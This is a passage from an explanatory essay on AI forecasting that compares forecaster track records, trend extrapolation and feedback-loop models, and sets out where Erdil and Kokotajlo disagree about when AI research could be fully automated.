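This record is good reason to doubt the panel's late dates, but it does not show that the earliest dates are right. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still forecast a late date for full automation, because he thinks benchmarks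 are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### Trends or models of the loop

In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor their group median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This favours starting from past trends, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

For AI, the difficulty is choosing which trend to extrapolate. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too low. He had also misread percentage scores. On a logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, and far larger than one from 10% to 12%.

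A trend line cannot show whether fully automating AI research would accelerate progress further, so Kokotajlo relies on a model of the loop. He expects full automation to speed up progress so much that current weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data, soon disappear. Erdil doubts that a fixed stock of chips and limited real-world data could support improvement over many orders of magnitude before the loop fades. Naam's low estimate of the loop's current strength somewhat supports this doubt.

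Both views allow for rapid progress in 2027, so a high benchmark score would be consistent with either. Erdil should raise his estimate if gains in software efficiency keep accelerating while experiment compute and staff grow no faster than before. Kokotajlo should lower his if AI takes over most research tasks and the pace of progress then levels off. Erdil and Kokotajlo make opposite predictions about a company whose AI does nearly all the research while its supply of chips barely grows, so that case would be the most informative.
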